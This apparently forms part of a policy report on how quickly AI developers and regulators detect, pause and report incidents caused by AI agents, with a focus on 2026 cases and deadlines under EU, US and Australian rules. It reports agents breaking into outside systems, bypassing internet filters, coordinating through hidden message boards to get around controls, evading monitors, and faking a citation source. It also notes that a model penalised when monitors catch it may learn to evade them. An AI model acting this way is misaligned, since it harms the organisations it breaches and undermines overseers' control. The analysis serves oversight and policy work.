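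Anyone on call should be able to stop a run, but fewer people should be able to restart one. A mistaken stop usually loses some work, whereas a mistaken restart can repeat the incident. The person who approves the restart shouldn't be someone waiting for the results.

Under the third rule, OpenAI's tests would have paused on 27 June, and continuing would have required approval from the head of security, who might still have given it. A useful rule for a hacking test has to trigger when agents cross the test's boundaries, whatever they are doing.

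The restart conditions might have helped even more. If staff had replayed the earlier runs against the rebuilt server before resuming the tests on 7 July, they might have found the remaining route to the internet themselves.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which covers much of this. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

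The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These policies, controls and measures are the limits an operator sets to define the task or to ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An incident need not harm outsiders or involve hacking, so an unauthorised payment can qualify. A near miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

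By this definition, the message board that a team at OpenAI saw in late May was at least a near miss and probably an incident, because the agents had got around controls meant to keep them apart. With a category like this, the team would have had a reason to report the board to incident responders.

The practices follow the order of an incident:

- Prepare: build technical controls, and get the organisation and its staff ready.
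- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and protect the monitors.
- Respond: preserve evidence, and shut down the activity.
- Recover: verify containment before restarting.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and inform the public.

The agencies want a written policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with automated enforcement and ways to stop agents quickly. According to The Vanguard USA, the policy should also cover failed controls and monitors that break down or are tampered with. National Law Review adds that operators should automatically shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents and revoke the credentials the agents accessed.

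Before a restart, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also show that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Senior leaders have to be satisfied with the remaining risk, and staff should record the decision.

If an incident happens during training, the recovery shouldn't reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make that behaviour harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises the model every time a monitor catches it, the model might learn to avoid the monitor and keep the behaviour.

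All ten practices are voluntary. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on isolating AI models during tests. National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. This prediction is plausible because courts and insurers need some standard.

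The guidance does not specify how fast "rapidly" is, and the agencies leave a common severity scale to future work, so each company still chooses its own triggers. Under the guidance, developers should revoke the credentials they control, as TechRadar points out, so a victim like the supplier has to cancel its own.

The definition of a control incident excludes attacks in which someone slips instructions to an agent through a web page or document. That distinction is useful for assigning blame afterwards, but it's a bad basis for deciding whether to stop an agent, because a responder who sees records leaving a database can't wait to find out who gave the instructions.

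NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published on 2 November, says the agency is exploring new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. MeriTalk reports that NIST's updated guidance on incident response may include a separate part on AI malfunctions and unintended actions. On 3 December, CISA called for tighter access controls and advance authorisation so that organisations can contain intrusions by AI agents faster, according to *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026). That advice is for government agencies and critical infrastructure under attack, but their responders face the same problem as the analyst who had to wait for her manager.

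### Pausing training and tests

The largest stops of 2026 covered whole programmes of training and testing. A developer has reason to order a stop this broad when many runs share a control that has failed, because ending one run leaves the others exposed to the same failure.

OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests within hours of the alert on 19 July, but a wider pause took longer. On 18 August, 29 days after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause may have begun before the announcement. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

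On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "critical" level of cyber capability, and it paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). A capability threshold can trigger a pause before an incident, although OpenAI's agents had already caused an incident by then.

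By 31 August, a month after disclosing its models' break-ins at three organisations, Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have reacted faster in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September, at most five days later, it had announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). However, the Associated Press tied the pause to agents' probing of US government websites over the summer, and the response was much slower if measured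 from those incidents.

A pause this large leaves computers idle while competitors carry on, so the company has reason to want strong evidence first. After a confirmed break-in, though, it already knows that a control has failed. It doesn't yet know how many other runs depend on that control, but it can pause first and investigate while nothing is running.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. An outsider could check whether the new safeguards stop a replay of the September run, but not whether the company is confident.

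At least part of the pause had ended by late November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Because that model was sometimes better than its predecessor at evading monitors, replaying old runs would not have been enough to show that resuming was safe.

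## How soon must others be told?

Pausing an operator's own runs doesn't protect an organisation whose systems an agent has already entered. Only the supplier could change the borrowed password, and only Services Australia could repair its Medicare portal, so both remained exposed until somebody warned them. OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach for about 29 days before it sent its email. Several laws now set deadlines of between 24 hours and 15 days for reporting AI incidents. Most start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and the company has to tell an authority rather than the organisation at risk.

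### The legal deadlines

The EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the Act's reporting rules as amended in July 2026. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which has its own deadlines.

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) summarises California's SB 53, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces New York's RAISE Act. Both state laws apply to "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful models. The Vanguard USA describes S. 5601, a US Senate bill introduced on 29 September 2026 that would cover the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers.

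| Rule | Who reports to whom | What counts | When the clock starts | Time allowed | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the EU's AI Office | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Since August 2026, but with little effect before December 2027 |
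| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, for signatories |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception that subverts the developer's controls and increases catastrophic risk | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Yes |
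| RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents | A determination that an incident occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| S. 5601 | The Pentagon's largest AI suppliers, presumably to the Pentagon | Security incidents that pose an acute national security risk | Unclear | 72 hours | No, it is before a Senate committee |

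Article 73 applies to few systems so far. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed the rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The Act also covers what happens when a company using a system notices trouble before the provider does. If the provider doesn't answer the company within 24 hours, the company takes over the duty to report, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains. This could matter for agents, because the business that runs one may see the damage while the developer sees nothing unusual.

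### Which incidents count?

A short deadline has no effect on an incident that falls below the reporting threshold. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts only if it results in death or injury. None of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described above is known to have injured anyone.

The EU code is better suited to agents because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face attack would very likely qualify. The Medicare breach might, depending on how serious a leak of file names and aggregate statistics is. The false tip to the Philadelphia police probably would not.

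OpenAI's takeover of a dormant German wiki, where its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts, also doesn't fit neatly into any of the EU code's categories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI had claimed that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed the code, but acknowledges this gap in it.

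The code mentions near misses, but a developer must report data on them only when the data seems connected to a serious incident. OpenAI would therefore have had no clear duty to report the message board that a team noticed in late May.

Some US proposals have a lower threshold. A draft described in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* would cover events in which a military AI system "could foreseeably cause" unintended harm or operates outside approved limits. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act Section by Section* (2026), a separate bill from June 2026 would require military contractors to report stolen weights within 72 hours, and concerning model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the issue is material.

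These definitions would catch more warnings, but they leave more to judgement. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies a related problem in Europe, where it is hard to judge consistently whether an incident meets the threshold for "serious". "Concerning" is vaguer still, so two companies could easily treat the same behaviour differently.

### The Medicare breach under each deadline

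OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August, 55 days after the break-in. The table uses that as the date OpenAI became aware of the breach and shows when a report would have been due if each rule had applied. OpenAI may have become aware somewhat earlier, in which case the reports would have been due earlier too.

| Rule | Report due | Days after the break-in | Why the rule might not apply |
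|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act or S. 5601, 72 hours | 15 August | 58 | Neither was in force, and the breach may be too minor for either |
| EU code, 5 days | 17 August | 60 | The breach might not be serious enough, and it happened outside the EU |
| Article 73, 15 days | 27 August | 70 | An internal research agent is not a high-risk system on the EU market |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 70 | The breach caused no known death or injury |
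| No deadline (actual email) | 10 September | 84 | |

A 72-hour deadline would have cut the wait from 84 days to 58. If Services Australia had still taken four days to begin repairs, the portal would have been open for about 62 days instead of 88. But none of these deadlines would have shortened the 55-day detection delay.

The calculation also assumes that a report would have reached Services Australia. All four enacted or agreed rules require reports to authorities in Europe or the United States, so the agency would have depended on OpenAI or one of those authorities to warn it. It couldn't have obtained a Californian report through a public records request either, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack.

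The two EU clocks also start at different points, which matters when an outsider notices an incident first. Article 73's 15 days start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, whereas the code's clock starts when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Hugging Face announced an intrusion into its systems on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. The code's clock would therefore have started four days later than one that began with the announcement. That delay is short, but a company that never checks whether its agents caused a publicly reported intrusion could put off the start indefinitely.

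### Can a deadline reward not looking?

Suppose agents from two companies break into similar databases on the same day, and a rule requires each company to report a break-in within 72 hours of finding it. The first company searches its logs daily, finds the break-in after two days and reports it on day 7, two days late. The second company rarely looks at its logs, finds the break-in after 200 days and reports it on day 202, within the deadline. Only the first company has broken the rule, although it reported 195 days earlier.

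A company that searches harder finds more incidents, and each one brings another deadline, bad publicity, and possibly a fine. Even so, a company has good reason to find a breach before an outsider does, and OpenAI is paying for an expensive review of old runs that keeps leading to new notices. A smaller operator that expects nobody to trace an intrusion back to it has less reason to search.

#### Starting the clock at suspicion

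One remedy is to start the reporting period before the company is certain. The RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours from when it learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. Article 73 similarly requires a provider to report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was responsible, and no later than ten days after becoming aware of the incident. The EU code requires a report if a link between the model and the harm is reasonably likely.

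This rule would have helped with OpenAI's 29-day wait, which the company attributes to completing its investigation. A reviewer who saw the agent retrieving non-public files probably had grounds for a reasonable belief that it had broken in, long before anyone could describe the full extent of the break-in. The rule would not have affected the preceding 55 days, because nobody at OpenAI is known to have suspected the agent then.

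The law would also need to specify whose belief counts. Before the Hugging Face attack, the team that had seen the message board knew more than the leaders of incident response. If the deadline runs from when any employee knows, a company has reason to make it easy for employees to pass on a concern. If it runs only from when senior managers know, the company benefits when bad news reaches them slowly. Counting every employee's knowledge seems better, though lawyers may then discourage staff from writing down suspicions.

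#### A duty to review logs

Only a duty to review runs would directly address the delay in detection. If operators had seven days to review any run in which an agent reached an outside system or used a credential, OpenAI would have had to review the Medicare run by 25 June. If the review had caught the breach, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by 28 June, making the wait ten days instead of 84.

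A company could satisfy such a duty with a monitor that misses most harmful runs, so a regulator would have to test how good the review is. A duty to read everything would also be very expensive and expose a lot of private activity to reviewers. Limiting the duty to runs with outside access or credentials would make it more manageable and still cover the runs that caused the most serious incidents of 2026.

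The EU code already gives signatories a limited duty to look for problems. They must review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a way to report problems. This could help when a victim has noticed something, but it probably would not have helped in the Medicare case, where the victim seems to have noticed nothing.

A much less demanding measure would be to require four dates in each report: when the agent acted, when the first alert or complaint arrived, when the company recognised the problem, and when it notified others. The code already calls for the start and end dates of an incident. With the other dates, an authority could see if a company that meets every reporting deadline takes seven months to detect incidents. This wouldn't force the company to look for them, but it would make slow detection embarrassing.

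### OpenAI's voluntary framework

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary process for deciding which unexpected model behaviour to make public. Its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*), partly because OpenAI often waited to combine several cases in one report.

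Any employee can now flag a case. Safety and alignment staff establish what happened, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to disclose it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, they then place it in one of three tracks:

- If a case needs little further investigation, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
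- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, there is no fixed date. This track covers complex cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify outsiders.

OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for several of them, from 25 May to 9 August, so OpenAI published these cases between 38 and 114 days after finding them. In one case found on 25 May, a model already had the answer to a question about lakes but uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite a source. Six business days after that discovery would have been 2 June.

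The targets help less if OpenAI starts counting only when staff assign a case to a track, because a case could wait weeks to be assigned. They are still a clear improvement if OpenAI meets them, because other developers could check their own models for the same behaviour months earlier.

Publication could also help inside the company. In one of the six cases, models used a software repository as a message board, much as the agents did before the Hugging Face attack. A public report of that case might have reached the company's own incident responders.

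The framework is weakest for incidents that affect outsiders, because it sets no deadline for telling them. It also sets no deadline for publishing reports in the track for larger investigations, where OpenAI acknowledges the Hugging Face attack would have gone, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. OpenAI can still warn an affected party privately before it publishes, and it did tell Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

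OpenAI also decides what qualifies. The Indian Express reports that senior safety and alignment leaders determine whether a case needs further investigation, and that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until then, staff could classify an awkward case as complex and delay disclosing it without breaking any commitment. However, the framework can cover odd behaviour that caused no measurable harm, such as the wiki posts, while the laws mostly do not.

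A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to incidents that the law does cover. It commits the company to investigating an incident, checking whether it has a duty to report, and then reporting "within the required deadlines", but it adds no deadline of its own. The process also relies on information from the investigation and repair work. Under a 72-hour rule, staff would need to check for a reporting duty before the investigation was complete.

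#### What Anthropic and Google have committed to

Anthropic and Google signed the EU code too, so its limits of two to 15 days apply to all three companies. All three also fall under SB 53 because they train frontier models. Beyond those duties, companies largely set their own disclosure rules. OpenAI said in September that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosing misalignment.

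Anthropic has gone further in at least one country. The Straits Times reports that it signed an agreement with Singapore in October that covers technical exchanges on incident response, but mentions no notification deadline. Anthropic took nine days after discovering the false tip to tell the Philadelphia police, which would have met a 15-day limit but not a 72-hour one. Nobody can apply the same test to Google's May breach without knowing when Google became aware of it.

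### How sure should a company be before it gives notice?

On 13 October 2026, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's Coordinating Minister for National Security, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could understand events in real time. Two days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane replied that the company's rule is to give notice once it is "confident". He didn't commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one, according to The Straits Times.

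Lehane also said that some governments want a thorough analysis with the first notice, while others want to know as soon as OpenAI does. He said that governments should set their own deadlines but that common standards would help. OpenAI is working with Australia on recommendations for formal reporting. This position is reasonable for a company that deals with dozens of governments, but it doesn't settle how confident OpenAI should be before notifying a government that hasn't set a rule.

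An affected party may be better off receiving a warning even when it is probably false. Suppose a false warning costs the party $2,000 in staff time. If the warning is real, each day of exposure carries a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million theft, or $10,000 of expected harm. Sending the warning immediately is better than waiting a day to check it if the chance that it is real exceeds about 17 per cent (2,000/12,000). If the check takes 29 days, the expected harm from waiting rises to about $253,000, and the threshold falls to 0.8 per cent.

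These figures are invented, and a false warning can do more than waste staff time. An agency might shut down a service that people need, or publicly accuse the wrong company. A notice that describes a weakness could leak and help an attacker before anyone has fixed the weakness. The threshold should therefore be higher for public disclosure than for a private warning, since the public can rarely do anything to protect the system.

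### A short notice first, details later

Staged reporting lets a company warn early, before it has all the facts. Under Article 73, a provider can submit an incomplete first report and complete it later. Under the EU code, the initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, and what the company has done or recommends. The company notes in the report anything it doesn't yet know. It sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of resolving it.

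According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act requires less in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company can realistically gather that in 72 hours.

In the password case, the analyst was sure at 10:10 on Monday, but the lawyers took 24 hours to clear the notice. The firm could have sent a staged notice at 10:30 with the name of the database, the time of the login, a request to change the password, a phone number, and a statement that it didn't yet know which records the agent had copied. Even if the supplier had still taken 30 hours to act, its exposure would have fallen from 62 hours to about 38. If the chance of theft was 1 per cent each hour, as assumed earlier, the overall chance would have fallen from 46 to about 32 per cent.

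Article 73 also gives providers a reason to report early if they want to test changes to a faulty agent. During its investigation, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

#### Too many notices

If companies send a notice for every suspicion, recipients could receive more notices than they can read. The operator with a million runs a day would send about 1,000 false notices and nine real ones if it passed on every alert. If a ten-minute check removed 99 per cent of the false alerts and none of the real ones, the operator would send about ten false notices and nine real ones. The first notice should therefore follow a quick check by a person, which takes far less time than an investigation.

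Reporting the same incident to several authorities is a separate burden. By 2027, a developer may have to report the same serious breach to New York within 72 hours, the EU within five days and California within 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says New York's deadline creates "another unique state standard". A single form that every authority accepted would save the developer time in the first days of an incident, when its staff are busiest.

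The EU has tried to limit duplicate reporting. The AI Office supervises developers that build high-risk systems on their own general-purpose models, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. These developers send the Office the incident reports that would otherwise go to national authorities. In sectors that already have equivalent rules, the European Commission's draft guidance would limit Article 73 reports to violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The code lets developers combine similar incidents in one report, but only if they meet the deadline for the first incident.

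Fewer duplicates would not help an affected party that gets no notice. The deadline for telling the affected party could be separate from the deadline for telling an authority, and much shorter, because the affected party's notice needs only enough information for it to protect itself.

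## Can governments act before the evidence is out of date?

Services Australia's Cyber Security Operations Centre works around the clock, but OpenAI's notice about the Medicare breach arrived in a mailbox that staff checked once a day. Australia's AI Safety Institute, whose job includes testing AI models, and the National Cyber Security Coordinator both heard about the breach nine days after the email, according to the documents described by Information Age.

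A report to an authority reduces harm only if the authority has the staff to receive it, the expertise to understand it, and the power to make the company respond. Most of the authorities that would handle reports about AI agents lack at least one of these.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the broadest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand technical documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

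Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt more than a fine. Such an order is also more useful during an incident, since a fine comes after the harm.

The Office first used its powers in late August, when it asked developers for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The requests came only a few weeks after the summer's incidents, according to Euractiv's *L'UE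 demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euractiv had also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, so the Office had at least one incident report by then.

It's unclear whether these requests were binding. Mondaq describes the Office's information requests in general as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that the Office titled these "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. For general-purpose models, Mondaq describes a separate power to require documents.

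The Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October, at least six weeks after it sent the requests, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so some replies may already have described safeguards for an older model. Six weeks is a reasonable time for checking whether companies follow the law, but it would be far too slow for an incident in progress. The Office's speed in responding to such an incident has not been tested publicly.

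#### Who can complain, and who reads it?

Insiders can report to the Office anonymously through a secure inbox. According to Help Net Security, other people and organisations can complain about AI systems that the Office supervises, but not about a developer's duties concerning the underlying model. Only companies that build systems on someone else's model have a formal channel for complaints about those duties.

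Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's database because the developer managed the model's risks badly. Unless the hospital had built a system on that model, it couldn't use either complaint channel to report the developer's poor risk management. The hospital would have the best evidence of harm, but it would have to find another way to get the Office's attention.

Governments also need enough staff to read the data they receive. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Office had 125 staff in late 2025, short of its target of 140. These staff, who included lawyers, economists and policy analysts, were spread over six units, only two of which handle the rules for agents. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. By comparison, METR has about 30 staff and works almost entirely on risks from agents.

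Headcounts are a crude measure, but the pay gap suggests that the Office will struggle to close the difference. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for technical staff:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior roles | $52,000–$109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, senior roles | $126,000–$175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–$340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices, senior roles | $241,000–$422,000, with some above $724,000 |

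No government can match the last row. The second row is more embarrassing for the Office because the UK institute is also a public employer. Gardhouse and colleagues add that it's unclear where the Office will get the computing power for its own evaluations.

According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and can formally alert it to EU-wide risks. The panel should help with difficult technical questions, but it doesn't provide overnight staffing.

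### Do regulators see how agents behave in use?

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers designed the AI Act for systems that change little after release. A developer notifies the Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. It then has to submit a framework for managing that risk and, by the time it releases the model, a report on its tests and safeguards.

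Companies write most of this before the agent meets real users, accounts and websites. An agent can then gain tools, work with other agents or take on tasks that nobody tested. Yet the duties after release are less demanding. A provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, but the business that runs it has no clear duty to carry out all the recommended oversight. A provider must report a serious incident if it can establish a causal link to its system, which is difficult when the harm came from combining one company's model, another's tools and a third's settings.

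Even after a report, the Act explicitly requires authorities to respond only if the incident involves a high-risk system. If it involves a general-purpose model, the Commission may choose whether to intervene. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that occasional oversight leaves regulators poorly equipped to monitor agents and intervene.

This is mostly convincing, but the Office can still ask about models after release. Arab 48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and the August requests asked about monitoring after release. But the Office doesn't regularly receive information that would let it know when to ask.

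A reporting duty that begins with a product's release would also not have covered the Medicare breach or most of the other known incidents of 2026, because they happened during training or testing. A better duty would depend on what an agent does. If an agent reaches an outside system without permission, the developer should have to report it, whether the agent is a product or an experiment.

The Office's staff couldn't read every log, but they would benefit from monthly figures on how many runs the monitors flagged, how many of those flags staff confirmed, and how long detection took. A sudden rise would give the Office a reason to investigate. The Office would occasionally have to test the monitors, since bad monitoring would keep the figures low.

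### Authorities in the United States and Britain

The US bodies that know most about these incidents have little power over the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which is not a regulator. The NSA's AI Security Center and CISA also depend largely on companies sharing information voluntarily. CISA can issue emergency directives ordering civilian federal agencies to disconnect a vulnerable product, but these directives can't stop a private developer's training run.

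In its AI Action Plan, the federal government told NIST to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, such as the "fly-away kits" that responders take to the scene. In May 2026, NIST was still proposing how to start. It planned to work separately on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction, possibly limited to national security and public safety. The Medicare breach could have fallen outside that limit.

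California's Office of Emergency Services is in nearly the opposite position. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report to it and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The office is used to urgent calls, but mostly about disasters such as fires and earthquakes, so it would need AI specialists to judge whether an odd test result is serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical skill, as its tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show. But it needs developers' cooperation to access their models, and it has no power to make them stop an agent or notify a victim.

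| Authority | Technical ability | Power over developers | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Growing, but short of staff | Can demand information, restrict models and impose fines | Information requests in August 2026 |
| CAISI and NIST | Strong on testing and standards | None; cooperation is voluntary | Workshops and the October 2026 practices |
| CISA and the NSA | Strong on computer intrusions | No general power over AI developers | The October 2026 practices |
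| California's emergency office | General emergency management | Developers must report; the attorney general can seek penalties | Receives reports under SB 53 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Strong on testing models | None; access depends on agreements | Published evaluations |

### What Australia's review produced

Australia's government announced a taskforce on 24 September 2026, when it made the Medicare breach public. The taskforce had to decide whether existing processes were suitable for AI-related cyber incidents (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). It would also consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether the law was adequate (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). The investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health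 portal*, 2026).

The Prime Minister's department ran the resulting review with five other bodies, including Services Australia. That agency had information the others needed, but it was also helping to review its own response.

On 10 November, 47 days after the announcement, the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, said the report described Australia's cyber protections as really good. Without the report, outsiders can't compare that assessment with the agency's failure to notice the breach in 84 days.

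The recommendations are also weaker than some news coverage suggests. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that they included mandatory incident reporting. The wording quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) also found no new duty or start date.

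Ministers promised more than the text requires. They plan a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and companies may have to notify the government rapidly and allow independent evaluation of their models. The bill is due in 2027. National AI standards, due by the end of 2026, should set out how companies should give notice, but the deadline for giving it was still undecided in November, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

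#### Protection and punishment

One recommendation would protect companies that promptly report incidents and near misses. It would extend the idea behind Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government may do with information that a company shares about a cyber incident. Companies could then be more willing to disclose warning signs like the message board seen in May, which they would otherwise have little reason to report. But the protection should cover only the report, not the conduct it describes, or a careless developer could escape any penalty by reporting quickly.

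Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a developer that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Bot Mutiny reports that AI researcher Toby Walsh favours criminal liability for the people in charge because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He may be right about deterrence, but the threat of prosecution could make lawyers delay a notice until they have checked every word. A separate, short deadline for warning the victim would limit the delay.

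Nobody has tested whether the Medicare breach was already a crime. Computer intrusion is illegal in Australia, but the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics.

#### The government's own delays

Services Australia can be slow to report its own incidents. A federal audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* covered 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 cases (71 per cent), the agency took 50 days or more to report the breach after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's 29 days was shorter, although most of the agency's cases probably involved personal data and a different kind of assessment. An earlier audit rated the agency's arrangements for cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some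 agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

The Australian Signals Directorate is also busy. It issued more than 4,400 warnings about possible malicious activity in a year, about 12 a day and 80 per cent more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. Experts have called for more staff and money for the AI Safety Institute and the new Office of AI, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* reports. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find the people to carry out its plan. Without them, a reporting law will mostly produce more unread reports.

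### Turning evidence into rules

Making a rule takes longer than answering an alert because the rule has to cover cases beyond the one that prompted it. Officials need to establish what happened, judge whether it could happen elsewhere and write a requirement that companies can follow. They then consult the people affected and give companies time to comply. If Australia based a law on the Medicare case alone, the law might protect government portals but do nothing about false tips to the police.

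The EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The code of practice took another nine months to write, with more than 1,000 participants. The Commission requested technical standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, expected them in the last quarter of 2026. The delay in the standards was a major reason for postponing the high-risk rules. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every 122 days, it grows nearly fivefold in nine months, the time it took to write the code.

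Voluntary guidance can move faster, though companies are free to ignore it. In May, NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident required actual harm. By 16 October, NIST, CISA and the NSA had published a definition of a "control incident" that didn't.

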